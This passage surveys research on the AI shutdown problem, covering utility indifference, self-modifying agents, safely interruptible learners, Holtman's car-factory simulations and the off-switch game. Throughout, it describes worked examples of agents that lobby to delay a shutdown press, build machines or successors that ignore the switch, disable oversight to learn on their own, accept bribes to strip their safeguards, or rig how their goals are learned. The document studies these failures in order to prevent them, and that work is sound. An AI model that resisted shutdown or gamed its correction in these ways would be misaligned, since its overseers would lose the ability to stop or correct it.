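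Soares also doubted that an agent trained this way would behave the same in the real world. In training, people's wish to press the button never depends on what the agent does. A capable agent would notice that this is an exception, since ordinary physics explains everything else it sees. Once deployed, it would find that people do react to it, and its good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of how it would act. The author thought a neural network might learn the exception, but conceded that the objection was stronger than it had first seemed.

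After several revisions, Soares restated the idea as the agent believing that a random process, independent of its behaviour, determines how much people want a shutdown over time. He couldn't find a quick way to break this version, and agreed that such an agent would see no point in deceiving people about the button. But anyone could still win money from it by betting that people would want to shut it down as soon as it did something alarming. Soares thought the proposal had a good idea at its core but did little to bring a satisfying solution closer, and neither side offered a proof.

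### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the use of intervention. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and a motivated agent could easily do harm by changing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent should pursue its goal without using the delicate part as a means.

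Farquhar and colleagues start with a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. By an earlier theorem, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its utility. They break these paths by removing the arrows through which the action affects the delicate part. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under some default action. They prove that the agent can have no incentive to control the delicate part in this modified diagram, for problems with any finite number of steps.

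They illustrate the method with an agent on its way to an ice cream. A long path is worth 1 and a short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

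Causal indifference is a special case in which the delicate part is the shutdown request. Taylor's rule is another special case, mostly limited to single decisions. In the coin case, suppose the default is to watch the toss. The agent scores the arm as if the switch behaved as it would have if the agent had only watched, so the arm is worth 5.

The choice of default can also preserve some of the information that a fixed p discards. If the overseer would press during a fire whatever the agent did, the agent's calculation still links presses to fires, so the agent can prepare for those presses. But it won't prepare for presses provoked by its own mistakes, because those wouldn't happen under the default.

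The theorem is about incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues stress that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate part can still damage it as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet.

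They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive to influence users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted, though, even when the recommendations were random. The method could have the same weakness when applied to a shutdown switch, since an agent with no incentive to influence the switch may still break it while doing something else.

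The designer also has to know what would have happened under the default. Experiments can't generally reveal this for effects that unfold over more than one step, because the agent can't both take an action and not take it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assuming it stays in its present state. All three remove the incentive in the model even when the estimate is wrong, though a wrong estimate can still make the agent choose badly. Proving that a delicate part of the world is stable remains an open problem.

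## Agents that rewrite themselves or build successors

An agent that can edit its own code can remove any planning rule its designers gave it, including rules meant to stop it from steering the switch. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it scores a future in which it has changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question for agents that can rewrite themselves completely at every step.

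In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, like a move in a chess game, and the other picks the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that picks the function it already has leaves itself unchanged. (In another version, the agent picks a new policy, its whole rule for choosing actions.) Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. No real agent has this much control over itself. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate it on purpose, so that a proof that an agent will leave itself unchanged also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

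### Three ways to score a changed self

Their example is an agent that earns reward by playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives 1 at every step, whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent averages 0.3 per step when it plays well and 0.05 when it moves at random, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. After the rewrite, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would move at random.

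A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It values the rewrite at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value any plan could have, so it types the command.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It expects to keep playing well whatever it types, so it values both options at 3 and might choose either. For the same reason, it might damage its own circuits by accident.

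A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but it predicts what its changed self would do. If it changed itself, it would make one more good move and then random ones, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.05 / 0.1) = 0.75. This is less than the 3 it expects from continuing to play chess, so it keeps playing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Its designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and the agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent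 breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it. It also covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

The realistic agent still has the default reason to resist correction, and Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as its main risk. If its designers planned to let its utility function change as it learned more about their values, it would rewrite itself to stop the learning. The hedonistic and ignorant agents might accept a correction, but they might also ruin themselves without one. A designer who wants a dependable agent therefore has to find a utility function that leads a realistic agent to keep the switch.

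### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some existing reinforcement learning algorithms leave the switch alone for a simpler reason. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but these algorithms never take into account the reward they lose when they are interrupted.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore averages only 0.5, even without counting the unrewarded trip outside. A robot that learns from these averages will stay inside, although its designers gave carrying the higher reward because it was more important.

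Orseau and Armstrong's remedy has two parts. First, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy instead of changing what the agent observes, so the learning algorithm treats the interrupted actions as the agent's own choices. Second, the agent uses an algorithm that isn't misled by those actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

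They show what can go wrong with an agent that moves between two states. In the first state, it can earn 0.9 by staying put or 1 by moving to the second. In the second state, it can earn 1 by moving back, but people sometimes interrupt it and force it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying put is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, going back and forth is worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying put. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

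Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't take it into account. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b),

where r is the reward it received, γ is the discount (0.5 here), s′ is the state it reached and b stands for any action available there. An interrupted Q-learner does learn that the forced action earns nothing. But when it estimates the value of moving to the second state, it uses the best action there, which is still worth 2. It therefore values the move at 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2 and keeps making it.

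Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If people force that action, its low value lowers the estimate for the move into the second state, so the agent learns to avoid that state. The correction, as Arbital describes it, is to update the estimate after an interruption as if the agent had gone on to take its best action and received the reward expected from it.

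Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result for Q-learning from interruptions to any change somebody makes to an agent's actions. They also show that Sarsa can ignore such changes if it learns from the next action its own policy would pick, instead of the one somebody imposes. By contrast, methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward can learn to hide from an overseer or disable the switch. However, an agent that ignores changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself. Everitt's ignorant agent has the same weakness because it too plans as if its present policy will always be in control.

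The proof for Q-learning needs conditions that a real switch might not meet. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must be temporary, which rules out a permanent shutdown. Pressing the switch must also sometimes fail to interrupt the agent during training, although the probability that it works can rise towards 1.

The more serious limit concerns agents that can predict their own shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. They offer this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Arbital replies that the algorithms are interruptible only because they don't take interruptions into account. Q-learning and the idealised agent both assume that they will always take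 the action they consider best, so they can't represent being interrupted. Corrected Sarsa could learn about interruptions, but its designers make it ignore them.

A more capable agent could predict that it will get less reward when it is off, even if it has never been interrupted. Changing what it learns from past interruptions would not remove that reason to resist.

### Theorem 6 and the heavy machinery

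The compensating term f makes the agent indifferent to a button press it can foresee, but gives it no reason to preserve its ability to respond to one. Soares and colleagues prove this as Theorem 6.

Let v(a) be the average U_N after a first action a when no press occurs, and s(a) the average U_S when one does. Suppose an action a* is better than another action, a#, by some amount ε under U_N, but worse by some amount δ under U_S:

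v(a*) − v(a#) = ε > 0 and s(a#) − s(a*) = δ > 0.

Theorem 4 states that the compensated agent prefers a*, however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows because the agent's expected utility for any first action a is v(a), so it gains exactly ε by choosing a*.

Even after a press, when the agent's utility is U_S + f, δ makes no difference because f equals v − s. Choosing a* lowers s by δ but raises f by ε + δ, so the agent recovers the δ it loses under U_S and gains a further ε.

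Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that must write the software for its heavy machinery before starting a construction project. It can make the software stop the machines safely after the shutdown button is pressed, or save a little time by leaving this out. In the table below, leaving it out raises U_N by 0.1 but lowers U_S by 1,020 because the machines would keep working with nobody in charge.

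| | Machines obey a press | Machines ignore a press |
|---|---|---|
| Average U_N without a press | 99.9 | 100 |
| Average U_S with a press | 20 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term f | 79.9 | 1,100 |
| Total with a press | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the shutdown button, even if it is 99% sure the button will be pressed. Without f, it would score the obedient software at about 21 and the disobedient software at −989. After the press, the agent shuts down as its designers intended, but the machines keep running.

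The same argument applies when the agent starts new processes or rewrites its own source code. The agent won't build an obedient successor unless that successor is at least as good under U_N as a disobedient one. This violates the fourth of the five conditions, that the agent should build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues expect this fault to be harder to repair than the outcome pump, because the compensation depends on making up for what the agent loses under U_S.

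### Compensation that changes over time

In the three-step model, the agent can calculate f at only one moment. Over a longer period, the right compensation changes with the agent's prospects, and somebody has to decide which value of f the agent should use to judge its own future. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argue that both obvious answers fail.

One answer is for the agent to judge the future with today's f, while its later self uses a new value. The earlier agent expects 100 under U_N and 20 under U_S, so today's f is 80. If a lottery win raised the 100 to 150, a press after the win would be worth 20 + 80 = 100 by today's f, 50 less than no press. The agent would therefore like its later self to resist a press, but the later self will recalculate f as 130 and be indifferent. This disagreement is a fault known as dynamic inconsistency. A realistic agent uses its present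 utility function to judge its later self, so it has a reason to rewrite its code to stop f from changing.

The other answer is to build the recalculation into the utility function, so that the agent judges each possible future with the f it would have in that future. The agent and its later self then agree, but the agent can change f by changing its prospects. Suppose deleting its shutdown code lowers U_S after a press from 20 to −1,000. Then f rises from 80 to 1,100, which offsets the whole loss, so any gain under U_N is enough to make the deletion worthwhile. This is the result of Theorem 6, applied to the agent's own code instead of the machinery.

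Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, which rewards the agent for worsening its own prospects in the event of a press. It suggests that designers should be suspicious of any formula that subtracts a utility function.

### The car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) argues that calculating the compensation differently can avoid part of this problem. He developed his design by simulating an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly.

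People can press a switch that tells the agent to stop making petrol cars. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the switch at the end of step 6. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards. An electric car is worth 1 throughout.

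Without compensation, the agent obeys the switch but tries to delay it. If lobbying has no effect, the agent builds petrol cars until the button is pressed and electric cars afterwards. If each lobbying action delays the press by half a step, the agent lobbies from the start and gains several more steps of petrol production. If each action delays the press by two steps, lobbying every other step is enough to prevent a press for the rest of the run. With a five-step delay, the agent needs to lobby even less.

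Holtman also tried adjusting the value of an electric car after the press. With each lobbying action worth 0.6 of a step, the agent still delayed the press at a value of 1.5 and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. Only a value of 2 removed the lobbying, so a fixed payoff is as hard to set here as in the three-step model.

Holtman's correction adds n − m to the agent's utility once, at the moment of the press. Here n is the total that an agent with U_N could still achieve from the world at that moment, and m is the total that an agent with U_S could achieve from the same world. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the strengths he reports. It built petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric ones after the press.

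The formula resembles the one used by Soares and colleagues, but it isn't calculated from the step before the press or conditioned on whether a press occurred. This matters in the factory because the agent often knows for certain that a press is coming, which makes an average over cases without a press undefined. When Holtman set the undefined values to zero, the agent went back to lobbying. He also tried dropping the conditions while still calculating the payment from the step before the press. That version scored the last step's cars twice, so if the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, it collected a spurious bonus of (9 × 2) − (9 × −2) = 36. An agent with enough influence lobbied for an early press to get this bonus sooner.

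In the coin case, Holtman's correction removes the gain from building the arm. By the time the arm presses the switch, the coin has landed tails, so n is 0. If shutting down is worth 2 under U_S, the compensating term is 0 − 2 = −2 and the agent's total is 2 − 2 = 0. Building the arm then has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as watching.

Holtman simulated a similar gamble. If the agent wins, car production doubles for one step. If it loses, it makes no cars in that step and an arm presses the switch. The agent based on the design of Soares and colleagues took the gamble at every probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5, and accepted at 0.6 and 0.7, as it should if it considers only the odds. The corrected agent still builds the arm if it has no other way to take a good gamble. Holtman counts this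 as a failure of the third condition, and suggests making the arm expensive and letting the agent gamble without it.

### Which losses the correction refunds

Holtman attributes part of the 2015 paper's negative result to that paper's model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In the factory, the utility function is part of the world and the agent can change it. Holtman's agent is realistic in Everitt's sense, so it judges its successors by its present utility function.

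After a press, such an agent's score for a future is what its later self actually achieves under U_S, plus n − m. With the numbers from the construction project, n is 100 and m is 20. If the agent keeps its U_S intact, its later self achieves 20, and the score is 20 + 100 − 20 = 100. If it corrupts its U_S and its later self achieves only −1,000, the score is −1,000 + 100 − 20 = −920. The correction doesn't make up for this loss, because m depends on what an agent with the original U_S could have done. Holtman proves that his agent will not make such a change if it brings no other benefit and there is some chance of a press.

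Damage to the world outside the agent is different. If the machines don't respond to a press, even an agent with an intact U_S can achieve only −1,000 afterwards. Then m is also −1,000, and the total is −1,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 100. Subtracting m cancels the agent's entire loss, as in Theorem 6.

Holtman's simulations show the same division. The corrected agent refuses to rewrite its utility function in any way that would worsen its later choices. But it is indifferent to whether the controller it gives a second production line obeys stop signals. It also won't give up a single car to prevent a fault that will later disable electric-car production, which it needs only after the button is pressed. Holtman's criticism of the 2015 model is therefore right about the agent's own utility function, but it doesn't rebut the heavy-machinery example.

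To handle that example, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 to U_N whenever an agent with U_S could achieve less than 5 from the current state of the world. The penalty is also included in the calculation of n, so it gives the agent no reason to change the time of the press. With the penalty, the agent gives up one car to prevent the fault and builds the line that can be stopped.

The penalty covers only what U_S measures. In the factory, U_S counts whole cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable line that produces only petrol engines. Holtman expects that most advanced agents would avoid this anyway, because uncertainty about which tasks they will need done later gives them a reason to keep control of their subordinates. He doesn't prove this, and an agent could keep control of a machine without making it obey the overseer's switch. He also suggests that, instead of describing a complete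 shutdown, U_S could reward the agent for quickly accepting a new U_N from authorised people, who could then name the machines to be stopped.

### What Holtman proves

Holtman proves that the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent with U_S after a press and exactly like one with U_N before it, where U_N includes the penalty. This covers the first condition and, apart from the penalty, the fifth. The proof makes three assumptions:

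1. The agent can always find a best action that leaves its utility function unchanged.
2. The values that its utility functions give to events don't depend on which function the agent holds.
3. Nothing else in the world reacts to which utility function the agent holds.

The second and third conditions, which forbid giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press, depend partly on engineering. Like any indifferent agent, Holtman's will press or disable the switch if doing so raises car production even slightly. Holtman therefore wants designers to make tampering difficult. For example, overseers could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to go on using U_N, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press. To disable this switch, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key.

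While working on the proof, Holtman found that an agent could exploit a failure of the third assumption. It could build a device that detects an agent with U_S and sabotages its electric production. The real agent still has the combined function after a press, so the device never goes off in reality, but it does go off in the imagined world that the agent uses to calculate m. If this lowers m from 20 to 5, the agent's total after a press rises from 100 to 20 + 100 − 5 = 115. The total rises because m is subtracted, and Arbital warns about this minus sign. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

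One remedy is to shield the agent's computer so that no device can detect which function it holds. But an agent with mistaken beliefs about physics might think it could build a working detector, which would give it a reason to try. Holtman prefers to change the calculation so that the imagined agents store the same function as the real one and differ only in which part of it they act on. A detector would then find no difference in what they store, and the proof needs only a version of the first assumption.

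That assumption can also fail. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction from its own utility function. In the simulation, the agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its uncorrected successor then lobbied to delay the press. With a further penalty of 10,000 for any change to the utility function, a successful bribe took just over 5,000 cars. No finite penalty protects the agent against every bribe, and none helps if something destroys the utility function. Holtman concludes that a proof of corrigibility must assume something about the agent's world.

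Even when the assumptions hold, the conditions may not cover everything an overseer wants. Holtman later found an agent that provably met every condition and still did some lobbying for other reasons.

### How much to pay for a working switch

The fourth and fifth conditions conflict whenever making successors obedient lowers U_N. An agent that maximises U_N before a press, as Theorem 5 describes, will choose the software worth 100 over the software worth 99.9, whatever happens after a press. This is true of any such agent, with or without a compensating term. An agent that keeps its machines obedient in these cases must accept a lower U_N. Its designers have to decide how much lower, a question Soares and colleagues leave open.

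Holtman's corrected agent shows how wasteful a strict reading of the fifth condition can be. In one simulation, it stopped production in step 6 to improve its petrol line, although it knew that people would press the switch before it could use the improvement.

Compensating the agent for only part of its loss can make it care about what happens after a press. Holtman tried giving it 90% of the usual correction. In the construction example, a press would then be worth (0.9 × 99.9) + (0.1 × 20), or about 91.9, with obedient machines, and (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10 with disobedient ones. Unless a press is extremely unlikely, the agent writes the obedient software. But it now loses about 8 points from a press even when the machines obey, so it also has a reason to prevent one. In the factory, this agent built the line that could be stopped and then lobbied to delay the press.

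An agent with causal indifference plans with a fixed press probability p, and so avoids this particular exchange. At the values in the table, it would write the obedient software for any p above about 0.0001, but the designers still have to weigh U_S against U_N in advance.

Holtman's penalty instead applies only when U_S falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0, the construction agent would avoid the software worth −1,000 under U_S. But it would still cut U_S from 20 to 1 to gain 0.1 under U_N, because both U_S values are above the threshold and the correction offsets the loss in U_S.

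Designers can't avoid the choice by telling the agent to preserve shutdown above all else. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Holtman raises a similar concern about large penalties for changes to the utility function. If the penalty were high enough, the agent would build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, and someone could get two cars from it by threatening to tamper with its utility function, even if the threat was barely credible.

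## Treating the overseer's action as evidence

Utility indifference and its successors give the agent a finished U_N and then try to make it indifferent to the switch. The opposite approach leaves the agent unsure what is valuable, so that it wants the information a press provides. It takes the press as evidence that it would do better to be off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists "indifference" and "uncertainty" as separate ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

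### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a single decision about a single act. The agent can go ahead without giving the overseer a say, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the act and wait, and the overseer then either allows it or presses the switch. The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer but doesn't know what the act is worth to them, while the overseer does. (The game assumes that one number can express this worth, an assumption that a version with incomplete preferences drops.)

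Suppose the agent believes that the act is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the overseer to decide, a well-informed overseer allows the act when it is worth 10 and presses the switch when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, so the agent waits and leaves the switch alone. It needs no compensation for being switched off, because the overseer presses the switch only to prevent a loss that they both want to avoid.

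In general, let u be the value of the act and π(u) the probability that the overseer allows it. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(u) × u] − max(E[u], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the overseer always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, because free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly. Δ is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, so even a confident agent gains by asking. If the act is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, the expected utility is 9.7 for going ahead and 9.9 for asking first. But the gain is only 0.2, so the agent won't ask if the delay would lower its expected utility by more than that.

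This argument depends on the press being evidence about the value of the act. If something presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth −1, half of the act's −2, which is worse than switching off. Waiting for a random press only averages the results of going ahead and switching off, so it can't beat the better of the two. The agent therefore treats a press by its overseer differently from one caused by lightning. Causal indifference ignores this evidence because it reasons from do(press), which treats the press as an intervention.

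The agent also passes the coin test. Tails and shutting down are both worth 0, and no compensating term raises either value. Building the arm is therefore worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as watching, so even a slight loss of utility from building it is enough to stop the agent. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by pumping through its overseer.

### Overseers who make mistakes

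Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the act is worth. In the first example, waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7. An agent that is more confident that the act is good will tolerate fewer mistakes from the overseer.

| Probability that the act is worth 10 | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting if the overseer never errs | Error rate above which the agent stops waiting |
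|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Above these rates, the first agent switches itself off and the other two go ahead without asking.

Sometimes the agent is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. In their own model of error, the overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

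Δ = σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(u) is how fast the probability of approval rises with the value of the act, and C is the event that the overseer overrules what the agent would otherwise have done. The first term is what the agent gains because the overseer tends to allow better acts, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would lose by waiting if the overseer's decisions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

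A designer might try to get the agent to defer by making it less sure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to wait, but the agent became less useful once it was more uncertain than its evidence justified. The loss was larger when the agent had more acts to choose from. In his university lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick adds that if an agent always sees some chance of harm, it will ask about everything, so its users gain little from automation. He also points out that it may be hard to ensure that the agent does what it announced.

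### An agent with nothing left to learn

An agent that is certain an act is worth 10 expects 10 from going ahead and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, where e is the chance that the overseer presses the button by mistake. Because the agent is certain, it would regard any press as a mistake. If the overseer never errs, the two options are equal. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.

The agent might also reach certainty without the overseer's help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has no other source of information about what is valuable. If there were one, the agent might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Suppose a test would reveal the value of the act in the first example, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the overseer is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6, while disabling the switch and running the test is worth 6. Arbital calls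 this the problem of fully updated deference.

An agent that is sure of its goal can still have a reason to keep its overseer, who may know something about the world that the agent doesn't. *The Veto Variable* therefore calls an agent's goal "settled" only if the agent expects an override to correct neither the goal nor the agent's mistakes in pursuing it. The paper's argument that agents gain from weakening human oversight applies only to agents with settled goals. This restriction gives an overseer little lasting protection, because an agent that keeps getting better at its work has less and less reason to expect useful corrections.

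### A wrong prior

Agents can also be certain, or nearly so, without good reason. The theorem about well-informed overseers assumes that the agent starts with the right probabilities. Suppose its programmers give it a prior probability of 0.0001 that the act is worth −20, when the right figure is 0.4, and the overseer errs 1% of the time. The agent values going ahead at about 10.0 and waiting at about 9.9, so it goes ahead without asking, although the act is actually worth −2 on average. If somebody pressed the switch anyway, the agent would conclude that there was a 99% chance the press was a mistake.

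*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a programming error can also make an agent ignore an instruction to shut down. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a person and an agent share a utility function that only the person knows. In Ryan Carey's example, a safe act is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One time in ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the agent believes that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the agent takes the risky act whatever it learns from the overseer, even if the overseer tells it to shut down. The error occurs and the risky act is worth −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes an average loss of 2.5 points. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the overseer's average payoff is negative whatever strategy the overseer uses.

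Carey then adds an override that makes the agent obey a shutdown instruction without evaluating it. The overseer can order the safe act and shut down any agent that disobeys. This policy has an expected value of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. But the faulty agent avoids the state in which the override works if it can.

A 2017 proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues has the agent follow orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the agent keeps following orders permanently. In reply, Carey describes an agent whose model doesn't distinguish a better act from a worse one. This agent predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and then always performs the worse act. If the better act was shutting down, the agent ignores every later instruction to shut down.

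Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015. They imagined an agent that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans but has to learn what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that they can stop any alarming behaviour by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. It is unsure which drug to use but not whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it would treat a complaint only as evidence that somebody is not yet satisfied.

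An agent that is uncertain about its values can therefore be corrected only on the points it is uncertain about. A shutdown switch is mainly for mistakes the programmers didn't foresee, and they are unlikely to have made the agent uncertain about those. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that programmers could verify, in an agent with no reason to remove it. The overseer would then depend less on the agent's prior, but the designers would again have to find a utility function that gives the agent no such reason.

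### Private information on either side

In the original game, the overseer knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best plan for both sides may be for the agent to act without asking, even if the overseer is perfectly rational and the agent shares the overseer's goals.

In the paper's main example, the overseer wants to delete some files. The overseer knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

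| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the overseer can base its decision only on the version number. Running the code is worth −1 on average under version 1.0 and 2 under version 2.0, so the overseer allows it only under version 2.0. This plan is worth (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The overseer can then infer from the request that the code is modern, and again allows it only under version 2.0. This second plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

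Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision alone. An agent that knows everything its overseer knows therefore never needs to ask. This is discouraging, since people worry most about being able to shut down agents that know more than they do.

Giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less, even when it raises the value of the best plan. Consider a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the overseer sees only the first digit, the agent should always ask. If the overseer sees the whole number, the agent should run one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the value of the best plan rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the agent less information can also reduce deference, as can letting it send a short message first. But if the agent can report everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which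 it always defers.

Garber and colleagues argue that even a plan that is best for the overseer according to the model's payoffs may be undesirable, because those payoffs may not capture everything the overseer cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model has only one round and assumes that asking is free. They note that the original results also need asking to be free, as Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed.

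### Feedback that selects the goal

In the off-switch game, the overseer can reveal the value of the agent's act but not change it. In other designs, the overseer's feedback determines which utility function the agent will have, so the agent may gain by influencing that feedback.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a utility function and pursue it at the same time. They define a learning process as a rule that gives every complete history h, meaning everything the agent does and observes, a probability for each candidate utility function U. The score of a plan is then

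Σ p(h | plan) × Σ p(U | h) × U(h),

where the first sum is over histories and the second over utility functions. The agent can raise this score by doing well under a given function, or by producing a history that selects a function under which it is easy to do well. The simple splice of U_N and U_S fits this description, since a press selects U_S. An agent that steers the switch because c is too high or too low is influencing which function it gets.

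A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right utility function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts. It is unriggable if the agent's expected utility function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates, doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced.

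Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10, while medicine is worth 1.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
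| Independently, either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, the child discovers an answer that was already settled. In the second, the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents disagree, but the child can't predict how. In the third, the child in effect picks a career by picking a parent, and asks the mother because that gives a score of 10 rather than 1.

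The child will even give up utility to get the easier goal. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both utility functions. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But a banker and a doctor would both have preferred to keep the extra point, so the child has accepted a certain loss by the standards of every goal it might adopt.

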